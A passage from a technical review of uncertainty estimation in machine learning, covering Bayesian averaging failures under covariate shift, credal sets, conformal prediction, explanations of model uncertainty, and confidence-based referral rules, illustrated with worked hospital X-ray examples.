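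They also argue that a prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. On data with a repeating pattern, a model whose prior allowed only periodic functions had a squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for one with a general-purpose prior. But it confidently extended the pattern to inputs far outside the training range. That confidence is justified only if the pattern continues there, which cannot be determined from the data.

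### When averaging gives worse answers

A poor prior can also make the answers themselves less accurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) averaged the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, this Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained the ordinary way. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

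The researchers explain the failure with pictures of handwritten digits:

1. The pixels near the edge are black in every training picture, so their value is always 0.
2. The network multiplies the weights for these pixels by zero, so the data reveal nothing about them. Their posterior is the same as their prior.
3. Ordinary training penalises large weights and pushes these ones to zero. Bayesian averaging draws them at random from the prior.
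4. If noise brightens the edge of a new picture, the ordinary network ignores it, but every sampled network adds a random signal.

Suppose 100 edge pixels brighten from 0 to 0.5 and the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 0.3. The random signal in a neuron then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.5 × √100 = 1.5. Averaging over sampled networks does not cancel this signal, because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the useful signal is 1 and two sampled networks add 1.5 and −1.5, their outputs are 2.5 and 0, which average 1.25 instead of 1.

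A hospital could have this problem if its old X-ray machines left a black margin and the new one printed text there. The problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant in the training data and changes later. Convolutional networks, which reuse their weights across the image, have the same problem with patterns that never vary within small patches. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and tested it on house numbers, Bayesian averaging was nearly 20 points less accurate than ordinary training.

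Deep ensembles and dropout largely avoid this failure because they stay close to the solutions that ordinary training finds and so leave out part of the posterior.

These experiments mostly used small networks, because accurate sampling takes a lot of computation. Accuracy also doesn't show whether confidence fell with it. A network that is right 44% of the time and reports 44% confidence is calibrated despite its low accuracy.

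As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data barely vary. This prior improved accuracy on most kinds of corrupted image and made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles. The average was still worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast.

### Choosing a prior over functions

A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that these failures come from bad priors. Most Bayesian neural networks have independent Gaussian priors on their weights, and few engineers could say what predictions those imply. Engineers could instead choose a prior over functions, which lets them specify how quickly the output may change or whether it repeats. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) does this by combining a Gaussian process prior with the Laplace approximation. The method improved results on tasks where the researchers had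 relevant prior knowledge, and was competitive with other methods at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

Giving a network a chosen prior over functions is hard. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, replaced the fixed activation function in each unit, such as ReLU, with a learnable one. Even a network with a single wide hidden layer could then match the priors they wanted.

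Another difficulty, D'Angelo and Henning point out, is that the methods they reviewed enforce the prior only on inputs that someone has to specify, which resembles training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Results in *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) support this concern. The paper's method had the best average rank at detecting unfamiliar rows in data tables, but on images its success depended heavily on which inputs the researchers used to enforce the prior.

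### Sets of distributions

Suppose a laboratory has tossed one coin a million times and found it fair. Nobody has examined a second coin, which might have two heads. A single distribution over heads and tails gives both coins a 50% chance of heads.

A Bayesian can distinguish the two coins by also assigning probabilities to the second coin's bias, perhaps spread evenly between 0 and 1. But an even spread implies a one-in-three chance of two heads in a row, compared with one in four for the fair coin, and nothing known about the second coin supports the one-in-three figure. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) notes more generally that a distribution involves more assumptions than just which possibilities are plausible.

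A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. It usually contains every mixture of its members. For the fair coin, the set contains only the distribution with a 50% chance of heads. For the unexamined coin, it contains every distribution, so the chance of heads ranges from 0 to 100%. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the ends of such a range as lower and upper bounds on belief. According to *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), the randomness within each distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the extent of the set represents epistemic uncertainty.

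The set should shrink as evidence arrives. One simple way to do this is to add two imaginary tosses whose results could be anything. After 8 heads in 10 real tosses, the chance of heads then lies between 8/12 and 10/12, or 67% and 83%. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, it lies between 79.8% and 80.0%. The number of imaginary tosses is still a choice. With ten, the range after 8 heads in 10 real tosses would be 40% to 90%.

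### How networks produce credal sets

The easiest method takes the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each label. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and measures epistemic uncertainty as the highest entropy in the resulting set of distributions minus the lowest.

This measure gives more weight to a single outlying network than mutual information does. Suppose 19 networks give a label 98% and one gives it 60%. The entropies at the ends of the interval are 0.10 and 0.67 nats, a difference of 0.57. Mutual information is only 0.04 nats because it averages over all 20 networks.

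Wang and colleagues also changed the training to make disagreement more informative. One network learned only from the hardest half of each batch of examples, another from the whole batch, and the rest from shares in between. This imitates a future in which difficult or rare examples are more common. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well epistemic uncertainty detected photographs from CIFAR-100:

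| Training | AUROC with mutual information | AUROC with probability intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Different shares of hard examples | 91.6% | 92.5% |

Each change added about one percentage point. The researchers also tested the method on microscope images of tissue from two medical centres whose scanners differed from those used for the training data. The method was better than an ordinary ensemble at choosing which images to reject. An older credal method, in which each network outputs the lower and upper probabilities directly, became less accurate as it rejected more of the images it was uncertain about. Gillis and Trappenberg describe that older method as promising because it had beaten ordinary ensembles at OOD detection, but that success did not carry over to the unfamiliar scanners.

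*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes another approach, credal Bayesian deep learning, which trains a Bayesian network for each of several priors and likelihoods and combines the results into a set. The review reports that this was more robust to distribution shift than a standard Bayesian network. But in the CIFAR-100 test by Wang and colleagues, it scored 88.0%, below the ordinary ensemble. The implementation may be partly responsible. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes an implementation that varies the priors but samples only one prediction from each Bayesian network.

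All these methods produce a narrow set when the networks' predictions agree, even if those predictions are wrong. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the width of the set on how much training data lies near the input. The method compares the network's internal features for the new input with those for every training example. Each example adds between 0 and 1 to the amount of evidence, $e$, depending on how similar its features are to the new input's.

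The set then contains every distribution that explains the nearby examples nearly as well as the best one does. If all of them have the same label, giving that label probability $p$ explains them $p^e$ times as well as giving it 100%. Keeping every $p$ for which $p^e$ is at least 50% produces these ranges:

| Evidence near the input | Probability of the label |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.3% to 100% |
| 10 | 93% to 100% |
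| 1 | 50% to 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% to 100% |

In a test on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, these sets grew substantially as accuracy fell, while those from other credal methods barely grew. The method, which needs only one network, also detected CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 91.8% for the best of six other credal methods.

The method's weakness is that it depends on the network's features. In the experiment where a network computed nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, a dog would have plenty of "nearby" evidence and get a narrow set of probability distributions. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and do not claim to have answered Li and colleagues' objection to uncertainty-based detection.

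### When a decision needs one number

Suppose doctors treat a patient when the probability of a collapsed lung exceeds 50%. If the system gives an interval from 60% to 90%, they would treat. An interval from 30% to 90% includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't determine whether to treat. The system could pass the case to a specialist, but if it has to give a single probability, it needs another rule for choosing one.

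A cautious rule picks the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected penalty over the distributions in the set. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, this prediction is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. For an interval from 60% to 90%, the rule gives 60%. It gives 50% for both the unexamined coin and the fair coin, so the prediction loses the distinction between them that the set was meant to preserve. Wang and colleagues call choosing a single representative an open problem and use the average of their networks' predictions.

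A set of distributions can still lead to a different action if some outcomes are much worse than others. Löhr and colleagues simulated a car that could take a long, safe route or a shortcut across three hazardous squares. The shortcut was better on average but led to a crash on about 27% of drives. The program had to plan from records with few visits to those squares.

One version of the program was designed to avoid the worst outcomes but used a single estimate of each square's risk. When the records contained no crash, it estimated the risk as zero and took the shortcut. The version with credal sets accounted for every plausible risk, took the long route and never crashed. But it would also avoid a harmless square that the records hardly covered.

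### Conformal prediction

Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have a formal guarantee like that of conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of a set of distributions. A common version works as follows:

1. Hold back some labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.
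3. With $n$ examples and a target of 80%, multiply $n + 1$ by 0.8, round up, and take the score at that position in order from lowest to highest. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine held-back X-rays have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. If the network assigns 98% to collapsed lung for a new scan, the set contains only that label. If it assigns 48% to collapsed lung, 45% to fluid and 7% to normal, the set contains collapsed lung and fluid.

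The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 80%:

$P(y_{new} \in C(x_{new})) \geq 0.8$

The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the nine old examples and the new one is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest eight is 80% (ties can only raise it). This holds even if the network is bad, though a bad network produces larger sets. Nine examples are also too few for some targets. A 95% target would require a tenth old score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include every label.

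The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Coverage could be 95% for normal scans and 40% for a rare disease.

Scans from an unfamiliar machine break exchangeability because their scores come from a different distribution. If the network gives the correct label less than 40% on half of the new scans, the sets contain that label only half the time. For an X-ray of a knee, no set can contain the correct label because that label isn't on the list. If the network is 98% confident of a collapsed lung, the set contains only that label, which looks like certainty.

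Reweighting can restore the guarantee after a known covariate shift. Each held-back example gets the weight

$w(x) = p_{new}(x) / p_{old}(x)$

which is how much more common that kind of input is in the new setting. The new input gets a weight too, and its score counts as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 80% of the total.

Suppose six of the nine scans came from machine A and the three with the highest scores came from machine B. Machine A produced two thirds of all scans at the old hospital but produces one third at the new one. Scans from A therefore get a weight of 0.5 and those from B a weight of 2. For a new scan from B, the total weight is 3 + 6 + 2 = 11, 80% of which is 8.8. The cumulative weight is 7 at a score of 0.60 and 9 at 0.90, so the threshold rises to 0.90. The set now includes every label with a probability of at least 10%.

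Reweighting works only if the weights are right and the relation between images and labels has not changed. If the new hospital uses a machine that produced none of the old scans, $p_{old}$ is zero and the weight is infinite, so the only safe set contains every label. Reweighting also cannot help with new diseases.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each label, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities. In a common version, the predicted probability of label $k$ with evidence $e_k$ is

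$p_k = (e_k + 1) / \sum_j (e_j + 1)$

With three labels and no evidence, the method gives each label a probability of 1/3. With 99 units of evidence for each label, it still gives each 1/3, but the distribution over possible values of those probabilities is far more concentrated. The method can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence that the labels are equally likely.

The right amount of evidence is hard to learn because training examples have labels but no record of how much evidence supports them. A loss that scores only the predicted probabilities treats 0 and 99 units of evidence alike. Engineers can add a penalty that favours one over the other, but then the penalty determines the uncertainty. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) cites several analyses that reached this conclusion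 and found that the uncertainty estimates are meaningful only relative to each other. Wang and colleagues cite a related result, that confidence bounds from evidential networks differ substantially from how much predictions vary between training samples.

### Are estimates of epistemic uncertainty complete?

Jiménez and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential networks all leave out part of what a model doesn't know. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

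- **Approximation error:** no setting of the model can represent the true relation.
- **Estimation bias:** limited data and penalties on large weights pull predictions away from the truth in a systematic way.
- **Data uncertainty:** a different training sample would have produced a different model.
- **Procedural uncertainty:** a different random starting point would have done so too.
- **Distributional uncertainty:** the inputs in use differ from those in training.

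Deep ensembles capture only procedural uncertainty, because all the members train on the same data. This can leave out a lot. If the estate agent fits a straight line to the same 10 house sales again, the line will be the same, so every member of an ensemble of such fits would make the same prediction. But fitting it to another 10 sales would typically change the predicted price of a house 40 square metres larger than average by about $32,000.

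Bias can also make epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric. A network that predicts both a value and its noise variance learns the variance from its own errors. If blood pressure readings have a noise variance of 25 and the network's predictions are always 10 too low, it learns a variance of 25 + 10² = 125. An engineer who mistook all 125 for noise would wrongly conclude that a better model could not help.

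Jiménez and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one feature. Where the true function changed rapidly and the data had almost no noise, an ensemble of ten networks fitted the function badly, overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and gave a low epistemic estimate. They then trained networks on 20 separate samples of the data, with 10 random starts for each, to measure how much predictions varied. By this measure, the epistemic estimates from the ensemble and the other methods they tried were too low.

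They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, checking for bias on held-out data, and using several methods together. The lower bound is only a rule of thumb because a wide enough prior can also make the estimate too high.

Other researchers question whether a model's output can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Tomov and colleagues that different combinations of ambiguity and ignorance can lead to the same best prediction. A formula that uses only the prediction therefore cannot tell those combinations apart.

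More informative labels can help. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) trained part of a network to estimate aleatoric uncertainty by predicting how much people disagreed about restaurant reviews. They used the disagreement between several other parts to measure epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with human disagreement, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. Much of that advantage is unsurprising because the network was trained to predict human disagreement. Few datasets record such disagreement.

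*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes the wider dispute over dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that this division cannot express everything that matters. Sale and colleagues replied in 2026 that the division is sound and that its apparent failures come from particular mathematical frameworks.

Alamri and colleagues propose to derive measures of uncertainty from a loss function instead of debating definitions. In one case, they measure how surprising a model's predicted labels would be under the true probabilities. If the model predicts $q$ and the truth is $p$, this is

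$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q)$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between the model and reality, called grounding. For an ensemble, $H(q)$ splits further into the members' average entropy and their disagreement.

Suppose five networks all give a scan a 98% chance of showing a collapsed lung when the true chance is 50%. Their average entropy is 0.10 nats and their disagreement is zero, while the grounding term is 0.60 nats. That term depends on the true probabilities, so nobody can calculate it from the networks' outputs. A hospital would need labelled scans from the new machine to estimate it.

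## Can a model's uncertainty itself be explained?

An ordinary attribution divides a prediction among the input features but doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. An uncertainty estimate is also a number that a model computes from its input, so similar methods can explain it. A doctor could see which part of a scan raised the classifier's uncertainty, and an engineer could see which kinds of patient the training data lacked.

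### Searching for an input the classifier would be sure about

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) adapts counterfactual explanations to explain a model's uncertainty. Its method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), looks for a small change to an input that would make the classifier more certain.

Changing the pixels directly can lower the network's uncertainty, but the change often looks like meaningless noise to a person. CLUE therefore searches with a variational autoencoder, a generative model in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The possible lists form the latent space. Because the decoder has learned from familiar images, it tends to produce plausible ones.

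1. The encoder turns the original input $x_0$ into a starting point $z$ in the latent space.
2. The decoder turns $z$ into an image $x(z)$, and the classifier computes its uncertainty $H$ about that image.
3. The program adds a penalty for differing from the original, which gives the total $L(z) = H(y \mid x(z)) + \lambda \lVert x(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$.
4. It moves $z$ slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then repeats steps 2 and 3, for at most 35 rounds.
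5. It highlights the pixels that differ most between the final image and the original.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, and the classifier's entropy is 0.69 nats. Closing the gap at the top lowers the entropy to 0.3 and adds a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Redrawing the whole digit lowers the entropy to 0.05 but adds a penalty of 0.6, for a total of 0.65. The search selects the smaller change because its total is lower, so the explanation highlights the gap.

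Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. They used data on law students' grades and on criminal reoffending. Each question showed one case on which the model was uncertain and a second on which it was certain, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. The four versions of the survey differed only in where the second case came from, and ten graduate students in machine learning took each version:

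| Source of the "certain" case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| A similar real case chosen by a person | 62% |
| A random real case | 62% |
| One step along the gradient of the uncertainty | 53% |

CLUE's advantage is large for a study of this size, but the participants were predicting the model's behaviour, which differs from deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

The explanation also depends on the autoencoder. When the researchers used a small one, encoding and decoding a digit the classifier was unsure about was enough to make it more certain, because the decoder left out the unusual details. The highlighted pixels then partly showed what the autoencoder could not reproduce. For an out-of-distribution input, CLUE returns the nearest familiar equivalent. If the autoencoder was trained on chest X-rays, for example, CLUE might turn an X-ray of a knee into an image resembling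 a chest.

### Dividing entropy among the features

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but use the average entropy as the payoff instead of the average prediction:

$v(S) = E[H(Y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S]$

The resulting values sum to the entropy for this input minus the average entropy over all inputs. A feature with a positive value makes the model more uncertain than usual.

In the example where $X$ sets the centre of the outcome and $Z$ sets its spread, the entropy is $\ln z + 1.42$ nats. The average of $\ln z$ is −1, so the value for $Z$ is $\ln z + 1$, which is −2.0 nats when $z$ is 0.05 and +0.95 nats when $z$ is 0.95. The value for $X$ is zero in both cases. The ordinary Shapley values did not change between the two cases.

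With an ensemble, the method can explain aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. For a network that distinguished 4s from 9s, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty. For another that distinguished 3s from 8s, the odd angle and small lower loop of an 8 increased it.

Watson and colleagues also tried the method on covariate shift. They trained classifiers on four data tables, including one each on breast cancer and diabetes, and added a little random noise to one feature of the test data. The altered feature then received large positive or negative values. The calculation needs no labels for the new data, so engineers could use it before they know which predictions are wrong.

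The researchers propose using the method alongside a shift detector, to show where a shift came from after the detector has found it. The test was also easy, because only one feature changed and its values rarely left the range seen in training. A new X-ray machine may alter every pixel slightly, so there might be no single feature to find. Watson and colleagues advise caution with any such attribution on inputs far from the training data, because the model has to extrapolate.

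### Forecasts with several outputs

A hospital that forecasts its patient numbers for Saturday and Sunday is predicting two outcomes, and its errors on them may be related. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the entropy payoff to such cases in three ways. The marginal version explains the entropy of each outcome alone, the sequential version explains the uncertainty left in each outcome once the earlier ones are known, and the joint version explains the entropy of all outcomes together. A feature's sequential values add up to its joint value. The sum of its marginal values minus its joint value measures how much the feature changes the dependence between the outcomes.

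Suppose each day's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 patients, and a flu outbreak raises the correlation between the two days from 0 to 0.9. Neither day's own entropy changes, so explaining each day's entropy separately attributes nothing to the outbreak. The joint entropy falls by 0.83 nats, but the standard deviation of the weekend total rises from 14 patients to 19. Planning beds for the weekend can therefore become harder even when joint entropy falls.

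Koenen and colleagues confirmed the blind spot on artificial data with four features and four outcomes. A feature that controlled only the correlation had a marginal value of zero for every outcome but made the largest negative contribution in the sequential version. The method can explain aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately only if the underlying model distinguishes them.

### Eight metrics for uncertainty attributions

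Researchers have tested these methods in so many different ways that their results are hard to compare. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, propose a common set of eight metrics for five properties:

| Property | What the metrics measure | Number of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether replacing the top-ranked features lowers the uncertainty | 1 |
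| Consistency | Whether repeated runs on one input give similar attributions | 2 |
| Continuity | How much the attributions change when the input changes slightly | 1 |
| Compactness | Whether a few features carry most of the attribution | 1 |
| Conveyance | Whether added uncertainty reaches the attributions | 3 |

They applied the metrics to a method by Bley and colleagues, using Monte Carlo dropout or a variant of it and computing an attribution for each run. The method treats the variance of a feature's attribution across runs as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. In the form tested, it omits the covariance between the features' attributions. For example, if two features have attributions of 2 and 1 in one run and 1 and 2 in another, both runs predict 3, but both features appear to cause uncertainty even though the prediction doesn't vary.

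Conveyance is the property designed specifically for uncertainty. One of its metrics, relative rank improvement, makes a single feature abnormal and checks whether that feature moves up the ranking. If its rank changes from $r$ to $r'$, the score is

$(r - r')/r$

A feature that rises from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and one that falls from first to fourth scores −3. The researchers tested a network that rated wines by moving one measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its training average. Integrated gradients combined with dropout scored 0.72 on average, while LIME scored −2.01. They also inverted the colours of 25 patches in each image of a handwritten digit. Every method scored below zero on these images, so the altered patches tended to fall in the ranking.

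The other two conveyance metrics compare the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how much they should vary, given the random changes inside the network. On the digits, integrated gradients scored up to 0.99 out of 1 here, although its rank improvement was about −0.33. The attributions therefore closely matched the network's internal variation without highlighting the altered patches. Schiller and colleagues aren't sure whether the attributions or the choice of patches caused the negative scores. The two kinds of conveyance score were almost uncorrelated across individual inputs.

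Relying on one metric can lead to a bad choice of method. On the wine data, Shapley values estimated by random sampling had the best continuity score of any method. But repeating the calculation on the same wine gave feature rankings with a correlation of about 0.01, so their order was practically random. The correctness metric can also mislead, because replacing a feature should lower the uncertainty but can instead create an unfamiliar input and raise it. The experiments covered only two simple datasets, so they are more useful for showing how the metrics work than for ranking the methods.

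### When the explanation is uncertain

The variance of an attribution across networks also shows how much the explanation depends on which network happened to be trained. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained groups of models on census data, varying the starting point and the training examples. For models made of decision trees, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as high on uncertain cases as on the rest. For neural networks, uncertain cases had about twice the variance of the rest with integrated gradients, but no more than the rest with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

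The people in the uncertain cases came from the same census as the others, although the researchers call these cases "out-of-distribution". They were cases on which the models disagreed unusually strongly or had unusually low confidence. Part of the result is also unavoidable, because Shapley values sum to the prediction minus a baseline. If the models share a baseline but disagree about a prediction, they must also disagree about at least one feature's contribution.

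Averaging the models hides this disagreement. Shaikhina and colleagues proved that an ensemble's Shapley values are the averages of its members' values. If a feature has a Shapley value of +30 points in one member and −30 in the other, its value in the ensemble is zero, the same as for a feature that neither member uses.

### Withholding unreliable explanations

Since explanations tend to be less stable where epistemic uncertainty is high, a system could leave them out there. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this on their random forests, using ten strengths of noise and 500 inputs from each dataset. An explanation counted as stable if at least 85% of the pairs of features kept their order. The researchers then withheld the half of the explanations with the highest epistemic uncertainty:

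| Data | Stable without withholding | Stable among those shown | Share of stable explanations still shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | about 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Beans | about 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | about 88% | 100% | 57% |

Nearly all the explanations the system showed for beans and rice were stable, but it also withheld about 40% of the stable ones. It worked less well on wine, where uncertainty varied less between inputs and so was less useful for choosing which explanations to show. For a neural network explained with LIME, withholding half the wine explanations slightly lowered average stability.

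Withholding half the explanations also cut the computation almost in half, because each LIME explanation in these experiments took 5,000 runs of the model, while estimating the uncertainty took 50.

A stable explanation can still be wrong, so Mikriukov and colleagues also tested the explanations by replacing their highest-ranked features with typical values. This changed the predictions much more when epistemic uncertainty had been low, which they interpret as a sign that those explanations were more faithful. But the confident predictions may have changed more simply because they started further from the average prediction.

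*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using uncertainty to choose the kind of explanation. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the explanation and reports that the model lacks training for this input. Otherwise, it gives a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a feature attribution if aleatoric uncertainty is low. The paper uses counterfactuals for ambiguous inputs because these inputs probably lie near examples of another class, so a small change would reach one.

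On ten data tables, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals when the researchers estimated it from neighbouring examples, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. When they estimated it by splitting the entropy in a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30. The evidence for withholding explanations is more limited. It is mainly curves showing how many explanations each threshold rejects, plus the most uncertain example from each of two datasets, one of glass samples and one of handwritten digits.

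The proposals differ on how to handle a very uncertain input. Zhu and colleagues would withhold the explanation, Antorán and colleagues would explain the uncertainty, and Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using more computation to produce a better explanation if the user needs one. More computation makes sense when the explanation method is noisy, but it cannot supply evidence missing from the training data.

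### A range of plausible explanations

A system could also show how much the explanation might change. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, calculate a range that should contain the explanation of the best possible model, not just of the one that engineers happened to train. They propose three methods:

- **The frequentist method** finds the most extreme explanations among all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.
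- **The Bayesian method** samples models from the posterior, explains each one and keeps the middle 95% of the explanations.
- **The conformal method** samples models from the prior, uses each to generate artificial labels, trains a new model on them and measures how far the new model's explanation is from the original's. These distances set the width of the range.

The researchers tested the methods on artificial data from known linear models, in which two of the three features were almost identical. For comparison, they also used a naive range from explaining 100 fitted models. The target was for 95% of the ranges to contain the true importance of a feature:

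| Method | Ranges containing the true importance | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive ranges were narrow because the fitted models tended to make the same error. In one example, only one of the two similar features affected the outcome, but the models consistently underestimated its importance. Agreement between the models' explanations was therefore poor evidence that the explanations were right.

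When the researchers gave the prior the wrong mean, only 75% of the Bayesian ranges contained the true importance. The figure for the conformal ranges was 99%, still above the target, although their guarantee also assumes a correct prior.

### Errors in the uncertainty estimate carry over

The main objection is that explaining a bad uncertainty estimate doesn't improve it. Suppose the hospital's classifier wrongly gives a scan from the unfamiliar machine a 98% chance of showing a collapsed lung and a 2% chance of being normal. The entropy is about 0.10 nats. If the average entropy on familiar scans is the same, the entropy-based Shapley values sum to zero, so their total doesn't indicate a problem.

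The other methods would also fail on this scan. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE only on roughly the 20% of inputs with the highest uncertainty, so they would not have run it here. A system that withholds explanations when uncertainty is high would show the ordinary heat map, and a doctor who knew about the rule might trust the map more because the system had not withheld it.

An ensemble helps only if its members disagree, and even then a gradient-based attribution of its uncertainty can almost vanish far from the data. Ulmer and Cinà proved that common uncertainty measures level off there, so their gradients are close to zero whether the measured uncertainty is high or low.

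The experiments don't show how often this happens with real changes in data source. They mostly used familiar inputs altered with noise or extreme values, or inputs selected because the models were already uncertain about them. Neither approach tests a model that is confidently wrong about images from another hospital.

Explanations of uncertainty could still help engineers find a bad estimate before a system is in use. For example, engineers could print text in the margin of some familiar scans and check whether the total uncertainty rises. If it does not, the estimate has missed the change, and a better attribution method would not help. If it does, they could then check whether the attributions point to the margin.

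## How should confidence guide a decision, and do people decide better with it?

A hospital that receives a label and a confidence score from its classifier can act on the label or refer the scan to a radiologist. The better choice depends on how likely the label is to be wrong and how the harm from an error compares with the burden of a referral. Probability theory combines these into a simple rule, but the rule works only if the confidence score is close to the actual probability that the label is correct. In studies, showing people confidence scores has usually changed how often they followed an AI system's advice, but it has improved their final decisions less reliably.

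### When to act and when to refer

Let $p$ be the probability that the label is right, $C_e$ the cost of acting on a wrong label and $C_r$ the cost of a referral. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, because only a wrong label costs anything, while a referral costs $C_r$ whatever the label. Acting is therefore cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_e < C_r$, which rearranges to

$p > 1 - C_r / C_e$

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should leave one unidentified. Their term for the choice not to answer is the "reject option."

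If a referral counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10, the threshold is 90%. At 90% confidence, acting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as a referral. A threshold of 99% would imply that an error is 100 times as bad as a referral. The workshop participant who wanted clinicians to set their own thresholds was in effect asking to let them decide how much worse an error is than a referral.

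The one-feature classifier in the discussion of Bayesian averaging had three possible scores for the same distant input, depending on how uncertain its weight was. The rule treats them as follows:

| Variance of the weight | Confidence | Expected cost of acting | Cost of referring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 1 | act |
| 1 | 96% | 0.4 | 1 | act |
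| 16 | 69% | 3.1 | 1 | refer |

Lowering the score from nearly 100% to 96% does not change the decision here. It would if an error had a loss of 50, because the threshold would then be 98%.

The rule can't be used to tell which of the three scores is right. If the classifier is right on 70% of such inputs, acting leads to an average loss of 3 per input. A hospital that believed either of the two higher scores would still act, and would lose 2 more per input than if it had referred.

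A miscalibrated score causes the same kind of loss on familiar inputs. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 scans with 98% confidence, but the first is right 980 times and the second 800 times. Under the rule, the hospital would act on every label from both. Errors would cost 200 with the first classifier and 2,000 with the second, while referring all the scans would cost 1,000. Underconfidence also wastes money. If a classifier reports 85% confidence but is right 95% of the time, the hospital pays 1 for each referral when acting would have cost 0.5 on average.

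Some errors can also do more harm than others. Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 50 to missing a collapsed lung, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a referral. If the probability of a collapse is $q$, reporting "normal" has an expected loss of $50q$ and reporting "collapsed lung" has an expected loss of $5(1-q)$. The hospital should report "normal" only if $q$ is below 2%, report a collapse if $q$ is above 80%, and refer everything in between. It would therefore send a radiologist a scan that the classifier calls normal with 97% confidence, but not one that it calls a collapse with 85% confidence.

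### When a second opinion is worth having

Radiologists make mistakes as well, and the simple rule ignores them. If a referral takes time worth $t$ and the radiologist is wrong with probability $e$, its full cost is $C_r = t + e\,C_e$, and the threshold becomes

$p > 1 - t/C_e - e$

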